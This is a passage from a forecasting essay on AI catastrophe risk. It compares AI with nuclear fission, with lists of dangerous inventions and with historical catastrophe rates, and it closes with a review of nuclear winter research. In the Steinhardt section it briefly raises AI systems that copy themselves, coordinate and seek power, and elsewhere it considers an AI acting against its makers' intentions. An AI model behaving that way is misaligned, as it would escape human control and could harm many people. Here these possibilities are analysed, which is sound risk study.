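If the entry covers bombs as well as nuclear power, the worst outcome is a nuclear war, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing about that risk from the accident record. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on whether power and bombs should be counted together.

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same materials. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that fissions easily. Most power reactors need about 4%, and bomb makers want about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes early, when plant operators have to remove the most unwanted uranium. By the time they reach 4%, they have done about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, and the same machines can do the rest. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium. A large power reactor makes more than 200 kilograms a year, and the Nagasaki bomb contained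 about six. Weapons designers can use this plutonium, although someone must first separate it from highly radioactive spent fuel, and it is harder to work with than the kind they prefer.

The institutions overlapped as well. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in 1946 and ran both the weapons programme and civilian research. Captain Hyman Rickover directed the Navy's work on nuclear propulsion and the commission's naval reactor programme at the same time. When President Eisenhower committed the United States to civilian nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the most readily available design was the one Rickover's engineers were developing for submarines. Versions of it went into the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and then into much of the world's nuclear industry. Ruttan adds that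 commercial reactors would not have been economic, at least until the mid-1970s, without the enrichment plants the government had built for bombs. Soviet engineers likewise based the Chernobyl type of reactor on the reactors they used to make plutonium for weapons. The "Nuclear Power" timeline in an appendix to Ruttan's book lists the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki between the first chain reaction and the first nuclear submarine.

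India's first nuclear test shows that civilian nuclear technology could also help a weapons programme. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a device in May 1974, which the government called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The test alarmed other governments enough that they agreed on joint controls over nuclear exports. The research reactor, however, had never supplied a power grid.

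Power stations have rarely been the route to a bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all tested weapons before they had a nuclear power station, and Israel and North Korea have weapons but no commercial nuclear power. More than 20 countries run power reactors and have no bombs of their own. Civilian programmes give a country trained people and sometimes a cover for weapons work, but closing every power station would not remove the existing arsenals.

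Shared history is also a poor reason for treating two technologies as one, because it would combine far too many. American aircraft killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and aircraft dropped both atomic bombs. Boeing could afford to develop the 707 airliner because the Air Force was paying for a similar jet to refuel its nuclear bombers. The first American satellite went up on a rocket the Army had developed from a missile. Yet the economists who list the airplane and the computer do not give them the same record as every weapon they helped produce. If a nuclear war broke out, a forecaster who went by shared history would have to count it as four catastrophes, one each for fission, aircraft, computers and rockets.

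A better way to assign responsibility is to ask what would happen to nuclear weapons if a technology didn't exist. Without aircraft, governments could still put nuclear warheads on missiles. They would still have the first atomic bombs without electronic computers, because the designers used desk calculators and punched-card machines. But there would be no nuclear weapons without fission, since even a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. By this test, fission is responsible for the risk of nuclear war, and the other technologies, including nuclear power stations, are not.

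The answer therefore depends on whether the entry names a product or the process behind it. Nuclear power is a product, like the airplane, and it has caused no catastrophe. Nuclear fission is the process behind it and is also used in bombs, just as bronze was used in spears. Lipsey's list includes bronze without excluding its use in weapons. A forecaster could choose either entry, but counting only nuclear power would oddly lower the estimated risk from AI by adding a case without a catastrophe, even though the same physics made nuclear war possible.

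Nuclear fission is a better comparison for AI than nuclear power, which is only one use of fission. People who worry about a catastrophe from AI are thinking of all its uses, including military ones, so a good safety record in one civilian use, such as power generation, would not reassure them.

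## Lists of technologies chosen because they looked dangerous

A forecaster could replace a list that economists made to study growth with a list of technologies that once looked dangerous, and check how those turned out. Nuclear weapons would be an obvious entry. But "looked dangerous" is a loose rule, and a forecaster who already has a view about AI could interpret it to support that view.

### Freitas-Groff's threatening inventions

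In his 2023 study, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and listed every one for which he could construct a story ending in something like human extinction. He then counted the fairly distinct categories among them, so that improved versions of an invention wouldn't be counted separately. The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, for example, could reasonably share a category. He checked for extinction, a more severe outcome than a global catastrophe, and no invention has caused it.

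With no events among *n* entries, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1), which Freitas-Groff wrote as 1/(2 + 2*n*). Counting by category, he estimated a 5.0% chance, or 1/20, that a threatening invention causes extinction within 50 years. So 2 + 2*n* equals 20, and he must have counted nine categories.

He also tried two other ways of counting. One treats every threatening invention as a separate entry. The other starts from today's emerging technologies, works out what share of them could plausibly cause extinction, and uses that share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening. The same algebra gives the number of entries in each case:

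| What counts as an entry | Entries | Chance of extinction within 50 years | Rate that would leave a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct category | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Number estimated from today's emerging technologies | 6.9 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimate varies tenfold between rows, although every row uses the same history. AI as a whole is more like a category than a single invention, since people worry about what any AI system might do, not about one particular model. That is a reason to prefer 5.0% to 0.6%. But as the last column shows, nine categories without an extinction are only weak evidence that the rate is low. Even if 40% of such categories led to extinction, there would be a 1% chance of seeing none in nine, so the record is strong evidence only against rates above 40%.

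Another weakness is that Freitas-Groff's estimate by category is nearly as high for the first ten years after an invention as for the first fifty. The ten-year estimate is 4.5%, which implies ten categories, one of which is presumably too recent to have a 50-year record. Ten years with a dangerous invention should carry much less risk than fifty, but with no extinctions to count, the formula can't reflect when they tend to happen.

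Nuclear weapons easily fit Freitas-Groff's rule. The formula assumes zero extinctions, so they count, like every other entry, as a case in which the feared outcome did not happen. That is correct for extinction, but it means the near-launches of the Cold War do not affect the estimate. If nuclear weapons are one of the nine categories, including them lowers the estimate for AI, since eight categories would give 1/18, or 5.6%.

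Freitas-Groff did not put much weight on these numbers. He thought threatening inventions were perhaps the most obvious reference class for advanced AI, but he suggested treating the estimates as an upper bound because they ignore all other information, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. That example is not very persuasive, because long survival shows that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe out humans, but for almost all of that time nobody had an invention that could. His averages across all the study's reference classes were 0.03% or 4%, depending on the type of average.

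There is also a problem of hindsight. A person in 2023 who imagines how an old invention might have ended humanity already knows that it didn't, and may find stories that nobody worried about at the time. *On AI Doom* (2026), an essay on the risk of AI taking over, avoids this by looking for fears that people actually had. It considers five candidates:

- Nuclear weapons frightened experts as well as the public, and the fear lasted for decades.
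- Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, led scientists to pause some experiments in 1974. They agreed on containment measures the next year, and the worry had never really been about extinction.
- The "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, cost an estimated $300–600 billion to fix, but experts didn't expect it to end humanity.
- The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, made some people fear that it would create a black hole. Physicists did not take this seriously.
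- Global warming has convinced some people that extinction is inevitable, but most experts disagree.

Only nuclear weapons have raised lasting fears that experts share, as AI has. If they are the list's only entry and count as harmless, Freitas-Groff's formula gives a risk estimate of 25%. That figure depends too much on the prior to be worth much, but it shows that a stricter definition of "dangerous" raises the estimate simply by shortening the list.

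*On AI Doom* also argues that diplomats helped keep nuclear weapons harmless by working hard to limit their spread. People usually take precautions against technologies they fear, so any list of feared technologies measures how often they cause disaster with those precautions in place. A forecaster can use that rate for AI only by assuming that people will be about as careful with AI.

### Working backwards from past catastrophes

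In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt started with catastrophes instead of inventions. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. He also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were far smaller.

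Eleven of the 17 events happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt noticed that among the larger events, those ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common. Catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity should therefore happen at a rate of about 0.2% a year, or once in five centuries. Over 25 years, the chance is 0.002 × 25 = 5%. This rate covers catastrophes of every kind, and it is measured per year instead of per technology, so a forecaster can calculate it without deciding whether fission belongs on a list.

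Steinhardt infers that a new technology cannot by itself raise the risk far above this base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. But that finding depends partly on how he assigns causes. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, and the armies that fought it relied on railways, aircraft and mass production, all of which are on the economists' list. Steinhardt classifies it as a war. By the same convention, a nuclear war would also be classified as a war, and not as a catastrophe caused by technology, however many people died. Yet Steinhardt accepts that technology could be "a direct culprit" in a large nuclear war. The best way to reconcile these positions is to ask whether the deaths could have happened without the technology. This test separates nuclear weapons from aircraft, because armies killed millions of people long before aircraft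 existed but could not destroy dozens of cities in an afternoon without nuclear weapons.

The European conquest of the Americas is a harder case. By common estimates, tens of millions of people died there in the century after 1492, perhaps a tenth of humanity, mostly from diseases that arrived on three-masted ships. The deaths were spread over several generations rather than a decade, so the conquest does not count as a global catastrophe. The economists' list therefore appears free of catastrophes partly because of where forecasters set the threshold.

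Steinhardt does not stop at the base rate. He asks what past catastrophes had in common, adding the extinctions of other species to his evidence, and finds three main groups of causes:

1. Natural events on a regional or global scale, such as droughts and changes in climate.
2. New organisms that multiply and are well adapted to their surroundings, such as a new disease or an invasive predator.
3. Coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power.

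His explanation is that a cause has to start out large or be able to grow. A drought can cover a continent from the start, while germs grow in number by multiplying and armies grow by recruiting.

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme in two ways. Their effects resemble those of a natural disaster, and they raise the worst-case damage from war, which was already a cause of catastrophe. In this account, they do not add a new kind of cause.

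Steinhardt, who works on AI, thinks it has more in common with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, like a germ. Developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than people can, and such systems might seek power, like an army. AI could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. His reasons for less concern are the harmless record of earlier technologies and the chance that AI will help prevent famines. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years, an estimate based on his own judgment rather than calculated from the historical data.

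This approach is better than a simple count because it gives a reason to think one technology more dangerous than another. But Steinhardt listed the properties after he knew which events had been catastrophic, and the properties are broad. Computer viruses copy themselves, some change to avoid detection, and they have spread around the world since the 1980s without killing many people. If copying and adapting were enough, computer viruses should have been much deadlier. A germ attacks the body directly, while software needs some way to affect the physical world. AI might well find one, but its resemblance to a germ doesn't explain how it would do so.

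### Cherry-picking in both directions

Fission has not caused a global catastrophe, so counting it as another harmless technology would lower the estimate of risk from AI. A critic can accuse a forecaster who leaves it out of dropping the most threatening technology in history and then declaring technologies safe, but this objection works only if fission should count as worse than harmless. A forecaster might think it should, because nuclear war was a real possibility for decades and an entry of "no catastrophe" doesn't reflect how likely it was.

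The opposite objection is that adding fission *because* it is threatening decides the answer in advance. A car insurer may compare a new customer who drives a sports car with other sports car drivers, but not with drivers who have crashed, because that group's crash rate is 100% by construction. Choosing technologies for the harm they did, or nearly did, makes the same mistake. A forecaster who adds fission because of the near-launches of nuclear weapons cannot also count them as independent evidence that dangerous technologies often come close to disaster.

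A forecaster may choose past technologies to compare with AI by their *capacity* for harm, provided that AI has a similar capacity and the list includes every other technology that has it. A bomb's destructive power is a fact about the bomb, just as a sports car's top speed is a fact about the car that an insurer can know before anybody crashes.

A fair procedure is to write the inclusion rule before looking at the outcomes, then include everything it covers, even entries that weaken the argument. The economists' criteria meet this standard because the economists wrote them for another purpose. A rule about danger might cover any technology if, before its outcome was known, scientists who understood it made a serious case that it could kill at least a tenth of humanity within a decade. AI and nuclear weapons both qualify, although many experts reject the case about AI. The collider does not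 qualify, because the people who feared it did not understand it.

A list of technologies that looked dangerous must also include biological weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme, in violation of a treaty it had signed. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, it stockpiled tons of smallpox. Smallpox kills about 30% of the unvaccinated people who catch it, and countries were giving up routine vaccination because doctors had eradicated the natural disease. Anthrax alone would not qualify for the list, since it doesn't spread from person to person. No biological weapon has caused a global catastrophe, but the Soviet programme did have accidents. In 1979, for example, an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Anyone who counts near-launches against nuclear weapons should therefore look for near misses with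 biological weapons too.

Ozone-depleting chemicals are harder to classify. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals down in 1987. Without that agreement, more people would have died of skin cancer and crops would have suffered, but the harm would probably have built up too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within a decade. CFCs therefore fail the rule, though they would pass a looser one, such as Freitas-Groff's, because it is easy to construct a story in which the ozone layer disappears and most life on land dies.

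A list of technologies that looked dangerous also leaves out those that were dangerous but looked safe, as CFCs did for more than 40 years. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in these compounds, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere, all year round, by the 1970s, before anyone was ready to respond. Nobody chose chlorine with the ozone layer in mind, so people were lucky without knowing it.

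The rule thus admits nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and perhaps one or two others if a forecaster interprets it broadly. A list this short is weak evidence of how often such technologies end in catastrophe. But a rule about destructive capacity covers both fission and biological weapons, so including both is not cherry-picking, while including only one would be.

### Electricity or fission

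AI arguably meets both kinds of rule, because it is spreading through the economy and serious scientists think it could kill a large part of humanity. The two rules lead to different comparisons, so it matters whether AI is more like electricity or fission.

The best-known argument for comparing AI to electricity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It argues that deployment will be slow because companies have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new capability matters much. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained only when they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and trained their workers differently.

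Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for accidents with AI and prefer nuclear power. Governments raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. Accidents also caused a backlash that held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar local consequences to discourage countries from deploying unsafe AI. They agree that military AI is a concern but leave it out of the comparison. That is a large exception when estimating the risk of catastrophe, because fission is on the list for its military use.

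In a May 2026 essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology and accepted half of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They summarise his answer in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Thompson agreed that AI was changing the job market slowly, as a normal technology would. But AI also develops abilities that its makers do not foresee, and Thompson thought the resulting dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, could justify unusually strict regulation.

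Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They give the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been far better than people at some of this work for years, and anyone can download it, yet defenders have used it to make systems safer. They recommend similar investment in defence against AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals to secure their computers.

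This is a reasonable position, but it means that the comparison with electricity cannot settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, but a similar delay with AI would not protect us if an attacker could do great harm without waiting for the economy to adapt. The argument has to rest on defence, which has worked better against some technologies than others. People can patch a computer, but after 80 years no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

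Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the need for enriched uranium is a physical obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch the few places that enrich it. They think AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and other countries can catch up with the best systems within months. They therefore argue that trying to stop the spread of AI would be costly and would probably fail. But the same difference makes AI look riskier than fission. If knowing how to build a bomb were enough to make one, far more than nine countries would have nuclear weapons.

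Several other critics of the nuclear comparison also focus mainly on policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to proposals, from OpenAI's Sam Altman and others, for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the analogy raises false hopes of controlling its spread and draws too much attention to weapons. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects advanced AI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical destruction. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda (2026) discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about a very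 different technology, and conclude that governments should regulate AI at home before attempting international agreements.

These critics may be right that an inspection agency designed for uranium would not work for AI. But two technologies can be similarly dangerous and still need different laws, as petrol and explosives do. The chart from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists catastrophic risk, arms races and the danger of miscalculation as things that AI and nuclear weapons share, while several of the differences it lists, such as the leading role of private companies in AI, concern who controls the technology rather than how dangerous it is. Another difference, that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", bears more directly on the risk. When the chart appeared in 2024, physicists had known for 79 years what an atomic bomb does to a city. People still disagree about how destructive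 AI could be, and that is the best reason to doubt that it belongs in the same class as fission.

### The objection that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor would object before a forecaster chose any such list. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call human extinction by AI "an event like no other". They reject all three classes of past events that they say forecasters have tried (animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with many deaths). They argue that none contains any information about whether people will build an AI far more capable than themselves or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

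Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Past car accidents are a good guide to future ones, and insurers who use different data may disagree by only about 20%. Political events are harder to predict. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from other treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much less comparable to past events. As evidence that forecasters are guessing, they cite a tournament held in late 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record.

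In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. The chance that an AI acts against its makers' intentions and causes a catastrophe might be zero, and further research could show this. They call such a risk "speculative" and compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more observations settled whether it would.

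The asteroid is an awkward example for them because its risk was speculative in their sense, yet the 2% estimate gave astronomers a good reason to keep watching. They would answer that astronomers have a reliable model of orbits and nobody has a comparable model for AI. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 5.0%, but it doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger is imaginary, and a 10% chance that it is real and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, should still put the overall risk at 3%.

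In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on past technologies, assuming that AI is similar enough to them to expect familiar patterns of adoption "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". A critic could ask why past technologies can be used to predict how fast AI will spread but not how much harm it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that economists have seen dozens of technologies spread but have no case of one ending humanity to study. But if that makes the reference classes too poor to support an estimate of 5%, it also makes them too poor to support the claim that AI is probably safe because the printing press was.

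The dispute over comparing AI with earlier technologies may make little difference in practice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the 2026 reply that rejects the comparison, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their rivals speed up their attacks.

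The objection is strongest for extinction, which has no precedent among humans, and weaker for a global catastrophe as defined here. Wars, famines and epidemics have killed large shares of humanity before, so a forecaster can at least ask whether AI would make any of them more likely or more deadly. People have asked the same question about nuclear weapons since 1945, with much better evidence about what the technology can destroy.

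## What a nuclear war could have done

The near-launches of the Cold War matter to an estimate of catastrophic risk only if a launch could have led to a global catastrophe. The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 150,000 and 246,000 people, according to Inter Press Service, or at most about 0.01% of the people then alive. Killing a tenth of humanity would have taken thousands of weapons, many of them far more powerful than those two, and the United States had such an arsenal by 1962.

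### The arsenals

| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | about 5 |
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| 1985 | about 23,000 | about 39,000 |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 nuclear weapons in 1967, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that Congress requested. The world total was about 65,000 in 1985 and had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023.

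The weapons also became more powerful. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. The first full-scale hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, released about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as much. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off because light nuclei fuse only at tens of millions of degrees. The fission bomb explodes inside the same casing, and its X-rays compress and heat the fusion fuel. Neutrons from the fusion can then split uranium around the fuel, so in many designs fission supplies a large part of the energy as well as the trigger.

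The area a bomb destroys by blast grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds, because much of the energy goes upwards or into flattening the centre more thoroughly. A one-megaton bomb has 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys only about 16 times the area. As missiles became more accurate, the United States replaced its largest bombs with smaller ones. The total explosive power of its arsenal fell from about 20,000 megatons in 1960 to about 5,000 in 1983, although it had more weapons in 1983.

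### From burning cities to famine

Until the 1980s, estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war covered mainly blast, burns and radioactive fallout. In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and colleagues argued that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the whole planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. By the time Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reviewed the subject, several other groups had studied it. The process has five steps:

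1. **Fires.** The heat of the explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in damaged buildings. If the fires merge, the rising air draws in wind from every side and nearly everything inside burns. This is a firestorm, and Hiroshima had one. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area, perhaps because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.
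2. **Soot in the stratosphere.** Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins 7 to 18 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, and soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also warms the soot, which makes the air around it rise. Smoke from the Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres in this way in early 2020, as the National Academies describe.
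3. **Cooling.** Each million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere cuts the sunlight reaching the ground by about 1.5%. Above about 5 million tonnes, each further tonne has less effect because the sky is already dim. Land starts to cool within weeks. The sea takes years, because its upper layer holds about 70 times as much heat as the soil does.
4. **Crop loss.** Growing seasons get shorter and less rain falls. Soot also damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light.
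5. **Famine.** Countries with surplus food stop exporting it, and the world's stores last less than a year.

In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues simulated the weather that would result from six different amounts of soot, and put that weather into models of crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. Five of the cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

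| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Left without food | Both, as a share of 6.7 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 15% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 23% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% |
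| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's main crops would provide 7% fewer calories, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, the loss would reach about 90%. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) found in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* that that much soot would cool the Earth by more than 8°C on average in two climate models, compared with about 5°C of cooling relative to today in the last ice age.

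A straight line between the first two rows reaches 10% of the population at about 11 million tonnes of soot. On these assumptions, a nuclear war would have to produce roughly that much soot to become a global catastrophe.

The famine figures are less reliable than the climate figures. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international trade in food stops and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and the rest nothing. That rule measures the size of the shortage, and real governments might do better or worse. If people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

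Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites later research suggesting that continued trade and a quick switch to other foods, such as seaweed and protein grown in tanks, could prevent many of the famine deaths, and possibly all. Jehn wrote with help from an organisation that promotes such foods, but he also doubts that trade would continue. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, governments restricted exports over a far smaller problem.

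### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned an earlier step. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, as in the first row of the table. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

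When the team placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometres, their results resembled those of earlier studies. Both sides therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two bodies of work and likewise traces the disagreement to the amount of soot and the kind of fire.

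Alan Robock of Rutgers University, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, and his colleagues made four objections. The Los Alamos team answered them in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019):

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The simulated city contained too little to burn. | New simulations covered a range of fuel loads. |
| The wind was too strong for a firestorm. | At 2.4 metres per second, it was light enough for one. |
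| The model left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in the smoke cloud. | This needs more research. |
| The simulation ended too soon. | Any soot that can reach the upper atmosphere is produced early. |

Reisner's team agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. The third and most serious objection concerns heat from condensing vapour. The National Academies say this heat can lift a plume by several kilometres, which could determine whether soot reaches the stratosphere.

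Independent researchers haven't checked either side's work enough. Jehn notes that other researchers can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code, while most studies of nuclear winter come from a small group of scientists and many reuse the same climate simulations.

Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, helped to explain the difference in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) by varying the amount of fuel in their simulations. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and there was no global effect. With 160 kilograms and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and dimmed the sun for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. The climate effect of a small nuclear war depends heavily on how much there is to burn in a modern city,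 which few people have measured.

In 1945 American bombers burned 461 square kilometres across 69 Japanese cities. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for a drop in temperature afterwards and could not detect one, but the measurements were poor and the fires were spread over six months. This is mild evidence against a large cooling effect from small amounts of smoke, but we can infer little from it about thousands of fires in one week.

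The Los Alamos result has the same limit, because it concerns a hundred small bombs and the superpowers had tens of thousands of mostly larger ones. Reisner himself told the earth science magazine Eos that the effect of a nuclear exchange on the climate was still unresolved.

### Reviews since 2025

The National Academies report did no new modelling and did not estimate what any particular war would do to the climate. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. Even for the later steps, results vary between models. When different models put the same 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, about two-thirds of it took anywhere from 2 to 8 years to disappear from the stratosphere.

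The committee did propose scenarios for others to model. Xia and colleagues assumed that every weapon hits an urban area, whereas the committee assumed that armed forces aim mainly at military sites. In its scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, only 20 of 150 bombs explode in or near cities, which would make far less soot. In a war between the United States and Russia, 400 of 2,000 warheads explode in or near cities, and each is at least 100 kilotons. In Xia's case with 37 million tonnes of soot, only 250 weapons of 100 kilotons were enough. A large war aimed mostly at military sites would therefore still harm the climate, unless cities also burn less than Xia and colleagues assumed.

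Newer simulations suggest that a nuclear war could also damage the ozone layer, and that a fairly small war in the tropics could damage it as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec presented the simulations in May 2026, as Le Page (2026) reports in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*.

According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 to review these effects and expects their report in 2027. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, notes that the panel uses the word "cascading" for failures that spread through trade and supply chains. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise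 food prices and disrupt power and water far from the explosions. These effects are plausible and could kill many people, but nobody has a well-tested way to estimate how many.

CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, who helped develop the idea of nuclear winter. It puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions and says that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, though this second figure is hard to predict.

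### A war in 1962 and a war in 1983

A nuclear war could have ended in three ways. In a limited exchange, the two sides would have stopped after using a few weapons, or a few dozen. Such a war could have killed millions of people, but even a war with a hundred bombs on cities, the smallest case in Xia's table, falls well short of a global catastrophe. The second possibility is a full-scale war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the third is human extinction.

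The threshold for a global catastrophe was about 310 million deaths in 1962 and 470 million in 1983, lower than today's 800 million because the world had fewer people.

The best evidence for the early 1960s comes from American military planning. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans as a consultant, recalled in a 2017 book that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a full American attack to kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Deaths in Eastern Europe, and from fallout in Western Europe and neutral countries, brought the total to about 600 million, or a fifth of humanity. These estimates left out deaths from a Soviet counterattack and from nuclear winter, which nobody had yet proposed.

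A war in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, might not have been so deadly. The American war plan had changed by then, and the president could choose to spare China or avoid cities. The Soviet Union could hit the United States with a few hundred weapons at most, although it had many more that could reach Western Europe. A full-scale war in 1962 could well have been a global catastrophe, but if American leaders had spared China, it might not have been one unless famine followed.

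The case is stronger for 1983, when false alarms could have led to a much larger war. That year a World Health Organization committee estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would kill more than a billion people outright. This was a worst case in which most of the world's arsenals were used. A 1979 study for Congress gave upper estimates of about 160 million immediate deaths in the United States and 100 million in the Soviet Union, together well below the threshold of 470 million. Deaths in Europe would have raised the total, but whether it passed the threshold might have depended on famine.

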